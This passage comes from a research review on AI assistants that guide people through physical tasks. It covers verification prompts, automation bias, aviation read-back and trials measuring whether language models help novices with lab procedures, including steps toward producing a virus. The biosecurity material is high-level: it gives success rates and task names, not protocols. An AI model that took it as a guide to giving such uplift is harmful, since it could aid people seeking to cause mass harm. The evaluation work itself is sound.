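The rule measures every loss in the same units, which works for wasted time but not for injuries such as burns. A designer has to decide how much delay to accept for a small reduction in the risk of injury. RegulAR's impact score isn't enough to make this decision, because it measures how much of the procedure an error disrupts rather than how badly it could hurt someone.

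Interruptions can also cause errors. Reason's work on omissions suggests that someone who answers a question while counting spoonfuls may lose count or skip the next step. The penalty for interrupting, *k*, should include this risk, so it is higher in the middle of a delicate action than between steps.

The rule also treats each interruption separately, although users remember earlier ones. Suppose a task has 30 steps, and at each step the user has a 2% chance of making an error that would lose them 20 minutes. With the earlier values of 80% and 10 seconds, each warning saves 19 seconds on average, so an assistant following the rule would give a warning at every step. Over the whole task, the warnings would save a net average of more than four minutes. But the user would hear 30 warnings in a task where they would have made fewer than one error on average.

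After a few sessions, the user may stop listening. If this reduces the chance that a warning works from 80% to 20%, each warning saves less than 5 seconds on average but still takes 10. The same 30 warnings would then waste more than two and a half minutes overall. The user might also ignore the most important one. Warning only when the assistant detects an error wouldn't solve this problem with current detectors, because many of those warnings would be false.

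An assistant that nearly always catches errors may also lead users to check less, which makes an error more likely when it stays silent. In Skitka and colleagues' flight task, people with a reliable aid missed many of the events that it failed to announce.

The evidence on how users react to false alarms covers only short periods. One participant in the PrISM-Observer study wasn't bothered by a needless question and felt that the assistant was just checking. Another was disappointed when the assistant failed to mention a step he had skipped. Arakawa and colleagues conclude that people tolerate false alarms better than missed errors. Zahid and colleagues designed ProcAgent on the opposite assumption for assistants that people use by choice, but they did not measure the harm from either kind of mistake.

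Neither position is likely to be right for every step, because some missed errors do more harm than others. The PrISM-Observer participants also used the system only once, for a meal they knew was part of an experiment. Testing whether they would tolerate the same question at breakfast every day would require a study that lasts weeks and records how often people ignore the assistant or turn it off.

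### Constant help or control

Users differ in how much help they want and when. One PrISM-Observer participant called herself careless, said she would turn on every notification and expected to enjoy it. Another, who cooked very often, wanted to hear from the assistant only after making a mistake. In the TRAFA study, 12 people preferred warnings before an error, seven preferred feedback afterwards and one preferred none.

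How people respond to an assistant's messages depends partly on their experience with the task. Of the 20 people who tried Pro²Assist, 90% found it useful, and those new to the task were especially positive. But 20% found its messages too long or too frequent, and most of them had done the task before. One experienced participant complained of having to wait for the instruction on a short, simple step.

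The argument for constant help is that people can't ask for help with errors they don't expect. Even experienced people make such errors, because attention drifts during routine work. Someone who has made a hundred lattes can still forget to clean the steam wand. The argument for letting people control when the assistant interrupts is that experts spend as long listening to a reminder as beginners do, but the reminder is less likely to prevent an error. People may also change a procedure for reasons the assistant doesn't know.

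The disagreement depends largely on how well people can predict their own errors. A cook who says he never forgets the oil may well be right, since he has seen the results of many meals. A beginner lacks that experience, and people's confidence in their own understanding is a poor guide to its accuracy. It therefore seems reasonable to let users switch off reminders for familiar steps they can easily redo, but leave warnings on by default where an error could injure someone or ruin the work.

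PrISM-Observer lets people choose which steps to cover and whether to get a reminder or a check, and ProactiveCoach lets them change the level of detail during the task. A check is often a good compromise for experienced users, because they hear nothing if they do the step and the watch detects it.

An assistant could also adapt to its user. Arakawa and colleagues suggest changing a check to a reminder if the user often forgets the step, and a reminder to a check once they know the task well. This would require an accurate history of what the user had forgotten. If a watch often fails to detect a careful cook wiping the pan, it could record the step as forgotten and start reminding them every time.

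## How assistants can get users to check their work

A verification prompt is a request for the user to check or show the result of a step before going on. Its wording affects whether the user looks at the work or just answers. Users can answer the simplest prompt, "Done?", without looking at anything.

### Five kinds of prompt

In SigmaCollab's notebook task, users have to pull out the correct peg on the binding machine before they punch the paper. Suppose it is the third peg from the left. An assistant could use any of five prompts, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to pass without looking.

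| Prompt | Example | Error it catches | How users can pass it without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | "Check your work before you go on." | One that the user already half suspects | Say "yes" |
| Stated sign of success | "Only the third peg should be sticking out." | A wrong result that the user can see, hear or feel | Assume the sign is there |
| Repeating the instruction back | "Which peg are you going to pull out?" | An instruction that the user misheard or forgot | Repeat the words, then pull the wrong peg |
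| Describing or photographing the result | "Count from the left. Which peg is sticking out?" | A wrong result that the user hasn't noticed | Answer from memory, or send an unclear photo |
| Stop before the next step | No punching instruction until a photo shows the right peg | A wrong result that the user would have left unchecked | Override the stop, or send a photo that the software wrongly accepts |

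A question that makes users look at their work can catch a mistake that "Done?" would miss. Suppose a user preparing to punch paper pulls out the fourth peg instead of the third. If the assistant asks "Done?", the user says "yes" because they believe they are. The assistant tells them to punch the paper, and the holes come out wrong. If it instead says "Count from the left. Which peg is sticking out?", the user counts, answers "the fourth", and can push it back in before ruining any paper. The assistant can also compare the answer with the instructions. The question has to leave out the right answer, since a user who is asked "Is the third peg sticking out?" can say "yes" without counting.

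The assistant should also ask what the user sees while they can still look. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots in simulated flights were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A user who expects the third peg to be out may sincerely report having seen it out when it wasn't.

A photo doesn't rely on the user's memory, but it can't show whether a screw is tight or glue has set. To check these steps, the assistant has to ask the user to test the work, such as "Tug the wick. Does it stay put?"

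A stop is the hardest prompt to ignore, but it makes the software's mistakes more serious. If the software wrongly rejects 10% of photos of correct work, a user who does everything right in a task with ten stops has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being blocked at least once. The assistant therefore needs to let users override a stop, but they can also use the override to avoid checking their work. Wrongly accepting a photo may be worse, because the user then continues without looking again.

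### Read-back in aviation

Pilots have used the third kind of prompt for decades. An air traffic controller gives an instruction, such as a new altitude or radio frequency. The pilot repeats it, and the controller listens for mistakes. Two studies counted these mistakes in recordings from American centres that handle aircraft between airports: *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) and *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017).

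| | Cardosi | Lennertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 47 hours, eight centres | 10 hours, one centre |
| Instructions | 3,576 | 1,169 |
| Wrong read-backs | 27 (0.76%) | 9 (0.77%) |
| Wrong read-backs that the controller did not correct | 3 | 2 |

Controllers corrected 31 of the 36 wrong read-backs, so about one instruction in 950 ended in an uncorrected error. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites a similar estimate, that these controllers catch as many as 90% of such errors. Controllers may do less well near airports, where they corrected only half of the errors in a study that Cardosi describes.

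Listening for errors is hard to combine with other work. In 2009, an air traffic controller distracted by an unrelated phone call didn't correct a pilot who read back the wrong radio frequency. The plane collided with a helicopter over the Hudson River, killing nine people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, American accident investigators named the phone call as one of several probable causes.

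Neither set of recordings includes flights without read-back, so the counts can't show how many errors read-back prevents. But if the pilots had just said "roger", the controllers could not have heard those 31 mistakes.

A correct read-back also doesn't guarantee a correct action. Lennertz and colleagues mention incidents in which pilots lost contact because they misdialled a frequency. Someone binding a notebook can likewise say "the third peg" and pull out the fourth.

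Read-back works best with short instructions. In Cardosi's recordings, instructions with five or more pieces of information made up 4% of all instructions but accounted for 26% of the errors. Pilots also made errors in 2% of the read-backs that repeated only part of an instruction, compared with less than 1% of full read-backs. An assistant that asked a cook to repeat five actions would mostly be testing their memory, so it should ask for the one detail that matters, such as the oven temperature.

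In a guided task, software has to check the user's read-back, as a controller checks a pilot's. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* describes a system that detected 81% of read-back errors in real recordings. Such software must distinguish changes in wording from changes in meaning. In examples from *SCOPE* (2026), a language model flagged a read-back in which the pilot repeated "heading 330" as "30", and accepted another that changed the phrasing but kept every value. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) also grades errors by their consequences, so a 1,000-foot error in altitude is critical but saying "two-fifty" for "two five zero" is harmless. In cooking, mishearing "teaspoon" as "tablespoon" triples the salt, but mishearing "stir" as "mix" rarely matters.

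### Closed-loop communication in medicine

Medical teams use a similar method called closed-loop communication. *Effect of blindfolding the lead resuscitator on frequency of closed-loop communication* divides it into three parts: one person makes a request to a named colleague, the colleague acknowledges it aloud, and the first person confirms hearing the reply. Successful use includes repeating the request. According to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the body that accredits American hospitals requires staff who receive a spoken order to write down or enter the whole order, read it back and get confirmation.

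HealthDay's *Repeat After Me* describes a test of read-back at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, where one doctor spoke each order and another typed it into a computer at the bedside. Before doctors used read-back, 9.1% of 70 orders contained an error. Most were wrong doses that wouldn't have affected safety, but in two the doctor had entered the wrong drug. After doctors began reading each order back, the next 75 contained no errors.

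Chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, but with no errors in 75 orders, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. The comparison was also before-and-after, so the doctors may have been more careful during the second part.

In practice, people often skip part of the loop. *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing* found that closed-loop communication made up a small share of what trauma teams said, and a smaller share with real patients than in simulations. Most confirmations were "yes" or "OK", which shows only that the listener heard something. Ulmer, Lutz and Müller (2022), in *Communication patterns during routine patient care in a pediatric intensive care unit*, found that nurses used more closed-loop communication in real care after one day of simulated practice. This result doesn't show that they made fewer errors.

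Read-back also can't catch an instruction that is wrong to begin with. The Pennsylvania advisory describes a patient who received two doses of Zosyn before the pharmacy pointed out that the drug is a penicillin derivative. Staff then stopped it, presumably because of an allergy. Nobody seems to have misheard the name, so an accurate read-back would have confirmed the mistake. Similarly, if an assistant wrongly tells a cook to bake at 250°C, the cook can repeat the instruction correctly and still use the wrong temperature.

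### Crews that saw the word "Verify"

To catch a wrong instruction, the user has to compare it with other evidence. Skitka tested whether people would make this comparison if told to, using the flight task in which students have accurate gauges and an imperfect computer aid. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs. In each pair, one flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive from the aid.

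The researchers also varied the training. One group learned that they could check the directives, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first learned about automation bias, the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them. The aid gave six wrong directives and missed six events.

| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
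| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, and learned about automation bias | 2.59 |

Only the last kind of training made a significant difference, and even the students who received it followed 43% of the wrong directives. Neither the word "Verify" nor a second person had a measurable effect. When the aid stayed silent, students missed an average of 1.85 out of six events, and none of the measures reduced that number. "Verify" could hardly have helped with those events, because it appeared only when the aid gave a directive.

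The small drop from 3.84 to 3.31 may still have been real, since each group contained only about 32 crews. "Verify" was also a weak prompt because it appeared beside right and wrong directives alike. Students had no reason to check one directive more carefully than another, and they could carry on without showing that they had looked. The experiment is good evidence against general reminders, but it didn't test questions that require an observation.

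Skitka reports that a companion study at NASA also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, although it had no pilots working alone for comparison. Mosier and colleagues tried making individual pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people check, or careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable and to check.

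### Making a check cheaper

Users may skip a check because it doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it.

In a hypothetical example, a user thinks there is a 5% chance that a part is upside down, and fixing it later would take two minutes. The user can expect a check to save 6 seconds on average (5% of 120 seconds). If checking means taking the machine apart for 30 seconds, skipping it is reasonable. If the assistant says that the flat face should be level with the rim, the user can check with a two-second glance, which is worthwhile. But an overconfident user who puts the chance at 1% would expect to save only 1.2 seconds and might skip even the glance.

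Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in small or medium ones. In a small maze, people could easily find the exit themselves, so the path saved them almost no effort. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route but took a lot of work to follow, and people who got them relied on wrong suggestions as much as those who got no explanation.

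In the format that made errors most obvious, the path changed colour after crossing a wall, and nobody followed a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this format, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate of following wrong suggestions could still be several percent. In another experiment, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

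The main experiments measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. If the highlighted path also led people to reject more correct suggestions, its benefit outweighed that harm in the large mazes, where overall accuracy rose.

The explanations had an advantage over ordinary ones because every wrong suggestion came with a visible contradiction. An assistant that misidentifies a part may explain its choice fluently, with no contradiction for the user to notice. An explanation is more useful when it points to something on the object. The user can check "This is the base insert because it is the wider of the two white pieces" by comparing the pieces, but can't check "this is the part that the recipe calls for" that way.

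### Worded doubt and deciding first

An assistant can also make users more careful by admitting doubt. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depended on the phrasing. The paper doesn't report how the phrases affected acceptance of right answers. This matters because an assistant that expressed doubt about every answer would probably lead users to reject more right advice. Such phrases help most if the assistant uses them mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

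In another experiment, clickable sources led people to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones, whereas explanations increased their trust in both. In a repair task, the equivalent would be to show the relevant page of the manual, provided the page is real and covers the model being repaired.

A stronger intervention is to have people think before they accept advice, for instance by having them decide for themselves first or wait before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which they reduced over-reliance but also made people follow correct advice less often. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so a product designer who follows user ratings might remove the measures that work.

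People can over-rely on advice even when they decide first. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), every participant answered each question before seeing the AI's answer, then chose whether to change their own. Participants also rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10 after each question. In cases where a doctor's first answer differed from the AI's, doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Because every participant answered first, the study can't show how much doing so helped.

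Deciding first may not help a beginner much. Someone who has never seen a binding machine can only guess which peg to pull. But beginners can often predict a result, such as whether a wheel should spin freely after they tighten the nut, and the assistant can tell from a wrong prediction what to explain.

### Prompts adapted to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested whether an AI could correct for too much or too little trust. People without medical training answered science questions and doctors diagnosed written cases, with 30 problems each. When a participant's trust fell below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When trust rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong.

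Most of the tests used a simulated AI. Among both doctors and the other participants, giving reasons in favour of the AI's advice when trust was low reduced under-reliance, and giving reasons against it when trust was high reduced over-reliance. In a final test, 60 people answered science questions with help from a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and half of them got explanations adapted to their level of trust.

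| | Same advice for everyone | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct final decisions, when trust was high or low | 58.4% | 67.8% |

This is one of the few methods with evidence of a benefit in both directions, but substantial errors of both kinds remained. The model was weak by current standards, so a better assistant would give people fewer wrong answers to follow.

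The researchers also tried slowing people down. Making participants wait 10 seconds before a final decision reduced poor reliance when trust was high. Showing the message "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds when trust was low didn't help, perhaps because it gave people nothing to evaluate. The message was also untrue, since the AI was doing no extra thinking, and users who found out would have good reason to trust the assistant less.

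The main practical difficulty is measuring trust. Participants rated their trust after every question, but asking a cook for a rating after every step would itself interrupt the cooking. The researchers tried to estimate trust from earlier answers and results, but the estimates correlated only moderately with the ratings (0.51 at best) and were poor at identifying moments of high or low trust. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, while users in physical tasks may not discover an error until much later.

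These experiments on explanations, expressions of uncertainty, deciding before seeing the AI's answer, and trust all used decisions or questions on a screen. A person could pause for 10 seconds over a diagnosis without consequences, but someone holding two glued parts together may not be able to. Looking at evidence on a screen also takes less effort than turning over a heavy machine. The results are probably a better guide to which prompts make people think than to how many errors those prompts would prevent in a workshop.

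### Do people stop reading repeated prompts?

People may stop paying attention to verification prompts, and some evidence supports this concern. Srinivasan and Thomason found that reasons against the AI's answer helped less when participants saw them every time. In the test with an overconfident AI, participants with high trust did worse if they always saw such reasons than if they never did. The researchers suspect that people examined the text less closely, although they didn't measure what people read. People may also have stopped paying attention to Skitka's "Verify" prompt, but it may have been ineffective from the start.

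Experts can miss errors too. The trade magazine Wings attributes missed read-back errors largely to habit. A pilot who has heard "10,000 feet" on the same route several times a day comes to expect it and may hear it even when the controller gives another altitude.

Read-back is also the best evidence against the objection. Pilots repeat instructions throughout their careers, yet they gave full read-backs to 71% of instructions in Cardosi's study and 74% in the one Lennertz and colleagues published 24 years later, with almost identical error rates. Pilots have a professional duty to read back instructions, and home cooks don't. But each read-back also requires a specific answer, and a controller is listening who can notice a wrong one. The word "Verify" had neither feature. So people may tire less quickly of a question whose answer changes each time than of a fixed reminder, especially if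 the assistant responds to what they say.

A common reply to the objection is that assistants should prompt users only at steps that are hard or impossible to undo. The maze experiment with bonuses gives this some indirect support, since people relied less on wrong advice when more was at stake. The participants knew the stakes, however, so an assistant should explain why it is asking, for example "You can't move the wick once the wax sets."

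Choosing which steps to check is difficult. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*, a survey of 92 staff at one hospital, identifies the choice of what to read back as one of the greatest challenges in designing a training programme. A step can seem minor because mistakes in it are easy to fix, but become hard to fix after a later step. For example, a user can easily reglue a candle's wick before pouring the wax, but not afterwards.

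An assistant can ask the user to check their work just before a step they can't undo. A dependency graph shows what must be ready by then. In candle making, for example, the assistant could ask the user to tug the wick and read out the thermometer before pouring the wax, instead of asking about each earlier step. Fewer prompts would cover the errors that matter most. But the user may have to redo more work if a check fails, so a part that will soon be hidden inside a machine needs its own check before the cover goes on.

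## What trials of AI guidance in physical tasks have found

To test whether an AI assistant helps people do a physical task better, researchers can give some people the assistant and others a manual, a web browser or nothing, then compare the results. Three such trials, all using AI systems from 2025 or earlier, gave the AI very different jobs. In one, the assistant delivered instructions it already had. In the other two, which took place in biology laboratories, people had to work out a procedure for themselves with the AI's help.

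### Short tasks with stored instructions

In *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) had 12 university students make tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and apply a tourniquet. The students did each task three times, once knowing only the goal, once with detailed paper instructions, and once with an AI agent on a HoloLens 2 headset. The order varied between students.

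The agent followed a stored map of the steps and used the camera to estimate the user's current step. If the user seemed to do a step out of order or took too long, it asked whether anything was wrong. A language model put the stored instructions into natural speech and sorted what users said into categories. The table shows how people did on their first attempt at a task.

| | Goal only | Paper instructions | AI agent |
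|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 20% | 29% | 70% |
| Steps with an error | 39% | 18% | 16% |
| Average time | 106 seconds | 144 seconds | 187 seconds |

People made errors in nearly the same share of steps with paper as with the agent, but failed far more tasks with paper. Perhaps the agent prevented the errors that ruin a task but not the minor ones. The gap in success could also be partly luck, because the groups may have been small. Bellos and colleagues don't state how many attempts each percentage represents. The success rate with paper, 28.57%, is two out of seven or the same ratio in a larger group, and the other two rates could come from as few as five and ten attempts. With groups that small, chance alone would give the agent at least this large a lead over paper about 12% of the time.

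Practice also made a large difference. People using paper instructions succeeded 60% of the time if they had first tried the task without help, compared with 30% if they started with paper. People working without help succeeded 67% of the time if they had used the agent first and 50% if they had used paper first. Bellos and colleagues take this as a sign that people learn well from the agent, but these groups were probably just as small.

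Participants rated their satisfaction with the agent at 3.00 out of 5 and the relevance of its answers at 2.67, the lowest of their ratings. So the benefit probably came less from answering questions than from taking people through a correct procedure step by step.

### Ten novices at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. The participants attempted a common three-day procedure. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model. Anyone who failed could try once more.

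The paper gives inconsistent counts of how many people in the internet group finished. The text reports that one finished at the first attempt and one more at the second, but gives the total as three of five (60%). The results for each participant show that three is correct.

| | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished after up to two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
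| Finished, and a test confirmed the result | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

One person in each group finished all three days without making the intended product. As with the spoiled notebooks and cocktails in SigmaCollab, completing the steps didn't guarantee the right result. These participants couldn't have seen the failure themselves, because detecting it required a laboratory instrument.

Ten people are too few to show whether ChatGPT helped. If it had made no difference, its users would still have had at least this large a lead at the first attempt about a quarter of the time. An expert also offered help to participants who were stuck, for instance with writing another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. This may have narrowed the gap by getting people in the internet group unstuck, or widened it by improving the ChatGPT group's prompts. Romero-Severson and colleagues present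 the study mainly as a test of how to run such trials, and conclude that the task was too easy to separate the groups well.

### The red-button problem

While preparing the pilot, the researchers had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that accepted video, speech and text. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The instruction was already clear, so rewording it wouldn't help.

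Romero-Severson and colleagues report that false details about equipment caused the volunteers substantial confusion. If an assistant mentions a red button that doesn't exist, a sighted user can see within seconds that it isn't there. But a beginner doesn't know whether the assistant has invented the button, is describing another model of the machine, or means a control of a different colour. An expert would ignore the instruction and use the right control, which the volunteers couldn't do.

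Video access didn't prevent the problem. Volunteers had trouble getting a good camera view of their work, and some found the assistant's frequent questions distracting or its voice annoying. Most ended up relying on text. The researchers then switched to o1 and encouraged people to use its "deep research" mode, in which the model searches many sources before it answers. This seemed to solve the red-button problem, even though o1 couldn't see the equipment. It may have found better information or made fewer claims about the controls. But its answers were often so detailed that people lost time finding the part they needed.

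### Eight weeks with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial by the research nonprofit Active Site. The participants were mostly undergraduates, half of them studying biological subjects, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. After the participants had four hours of training in how to use language models, the researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

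The tasks represented steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus involved can't replicate by itself. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. The assessors didn't know which group each result came from.

The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

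| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Core: producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Extra: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. People with AI completed that task about six days sooner on average. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet group, and that difference was significant.

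Many people made progress on a task without completing it. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate at every step except the last one of assembling DNA. The results for these steps aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for this estimated the chance that AI helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Another model, which pooled the tasks, estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

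The result for all three core tasks is much less certain. It is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of the internet group's rate or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

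The few who completed all three tasks also seem to have been unusually capable. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try producing the virus. If success at the DNA and virus tasks had been unrelated, fewer than 3% of either group would have completed all three. About twice as many did, so the same people tended to succeed at both. Because the trial included only a few such people, the main result depends heavily on how many happened to be in each group.

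### How people used the models

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. Without images, a model depends on the user to notice and mention that a sample looks wrong.

Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between success and either the amount of text exchanged with the models or the number of images. They could test this only for growing cells, the one core task that many people completed, and the estimates were imprecise. People also chose how much to use the models. Those in difficulty may have asked more, in which case the models could have helped them even though heavy users as a group did no better. The result is weak evidence that more questions or photographs wouldn't help, but it does suggest that simply encouraging people to use an assistant more won't solve much.

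Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the AI group's disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text.

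Hong and colleagues suggest that novices got less from the models than benchmark scores implied because they couldn't recognise a wrong answer or didn't know what to ask next. Experts write many of the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details. Beginners have to supply those details themselves, and they leave many questions unasked. Similarly, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that models score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams but aren't necessarily accurate when ordinary people consult them.

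### Bad plans or unskilled hands?

At first, the low success rate for assembling DNA seemed to show how hard the manual work was. Participants had to make a plan on the computer and request materials before they started. According to the original count, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who made a request asked for the right materials, but only 12 completed the task.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by the research organisations SecureBio and RAND, give a different explanation. Many of the 56 had requested several options, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. The analysts checked participants' notebooks to see what each person did in their last attempt:

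- 27 of the 60 chose the wrong combination of materials.
- Four chose the right combination but used the wrong method.
- 29 had a plan that could work, and 12 of these succeeded.

About 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole AI group. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who got the plan right may also have been better at the manual work, but it suggests that bad plans accounted for a large share of the failures.

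The chat transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice on this part of the task. Hong and colleagues also found that people with AI made their first requests sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right materials. The two groups completed the task about equally often, so the AI's advice may have been no worse overall than what people found for themselves.

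A bad plan is a mistake in Reason's sense. Even an assistant that tracked the user's steps perfectly would mark each one as complete if it compared them with the same bad plan. To prevent this, someone has to check the plan against independent evidence before the work begins, which is difficult for a beginner who doesn't know what a good plan looks like.

The contrast with the headset study may have a similar explanation. Bellos and colleagues' agent had the right instructions from the start, so it only had to deliver them and keep track of the user. The models in the Active Site trial also had to work out the instructions, for much longer and harder tasks. AI guidance may therefore help most when a product comes with a reliable manual, and least when the user needs the AI to invent the procedure and can't judge the result.

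### What newer models may change

The Active Site participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and got GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people and cope better with badly written prompts. Better handling of such prompts means novices need less skill to get a useful answer. The analysts expect that trials with newer models could show a larger benefit.

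This evidence comes from the models' answers, so it doesn't show how many more people would succeed at the bench. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed. Better advice about technique might have helped some of them, but others may have needed more practice.

Models are also getting better at interpreting laboratory results, which would help users check their work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks that use raw experimental data, including ambiguous images. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the models still had weaknesses. The test uses data already collected, but a novice has to know which picture to take and when. Two in five of the Active Site participants with AI never sent it a picture.

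Trained scientists seem to have some of the same difficulty applying AI to practical work, so novices' lack of knowledge probably isn't the only obstacle. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Researchers struggle to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. Luca Righetti, one of the Active Site trial's senior authors, writes in an essay for the AI evaluation organisation METR that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running such trials about every six months, testing several models in each, and using quicker benchmarks in between.

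### Guidance quality and misuse

Researchers ran the two laboratory studies partly to learn whether AI could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Such a person would face many of the same problems as an honest beginner, and might leave out an important detail, fail to recognise a wrong answer, or search for a red button that doesn't exist. An assistant's errors would mislead them as they did the volunteers.

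An assistant that learns to ask about missing details, detect mistakes and suggest useful checks will help students waste less time and ruin fewer experiments. Unless something else prevents it, the assistant will also help people who want to cause harm. Poor guidance is a bad safeguard because it fails every honest user to slow down a very small number of malicious ones, and because it disappears as models improve.

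Developers can instead restrict what an assistant will help with. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for using common laboratory equipment, because they think novices relying on AI are likely to fail at this point. But students and technicians use the same equipment and need the same help. Refusing only dangerous requests would affect far fewer honest users, though someone could try to hide a dangerous aim behind a series of ordinary questions. The Active Site trial can't show how well such restrictions work, because the researchers used models without safety classifiers, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests.

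### Are the results reassuring?

Some people find the Active Site trial reassuring. In early 2025, o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, which suggested that it might guide novices well. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group. In fact, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed them. Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk somewhat after seeing these results. Others took the low completion rates as confirmation that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through experience and find hard to put into words.

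The trial also made some things easier than they would be for someone acting alone, who would have more ways to fail. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. They did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, and some tasks were simpler than the real work.

The reanalysis weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. If many people failed because they had a bad plan, better advice could remove part of the barrier without improving anyone's manual skill. Growing cells supposedly requires a mentor, yet 55% of the trial's internet group learned to do it within eight weeks. This also suggests that practical skill may be less of an obstacle than experts had assumed, at least for that task.

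The essay *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because AI will make experts dangerous sooner and experts' gains therefore matter more for the most serious risks. A trained biologist can spot a false answer, ask a precise follow-up and carry out good advice, so the same model could help them much more. Neither laboratory trial tested this. However, there are far more novices than experts, so even a small increase in what novices can do could matter.

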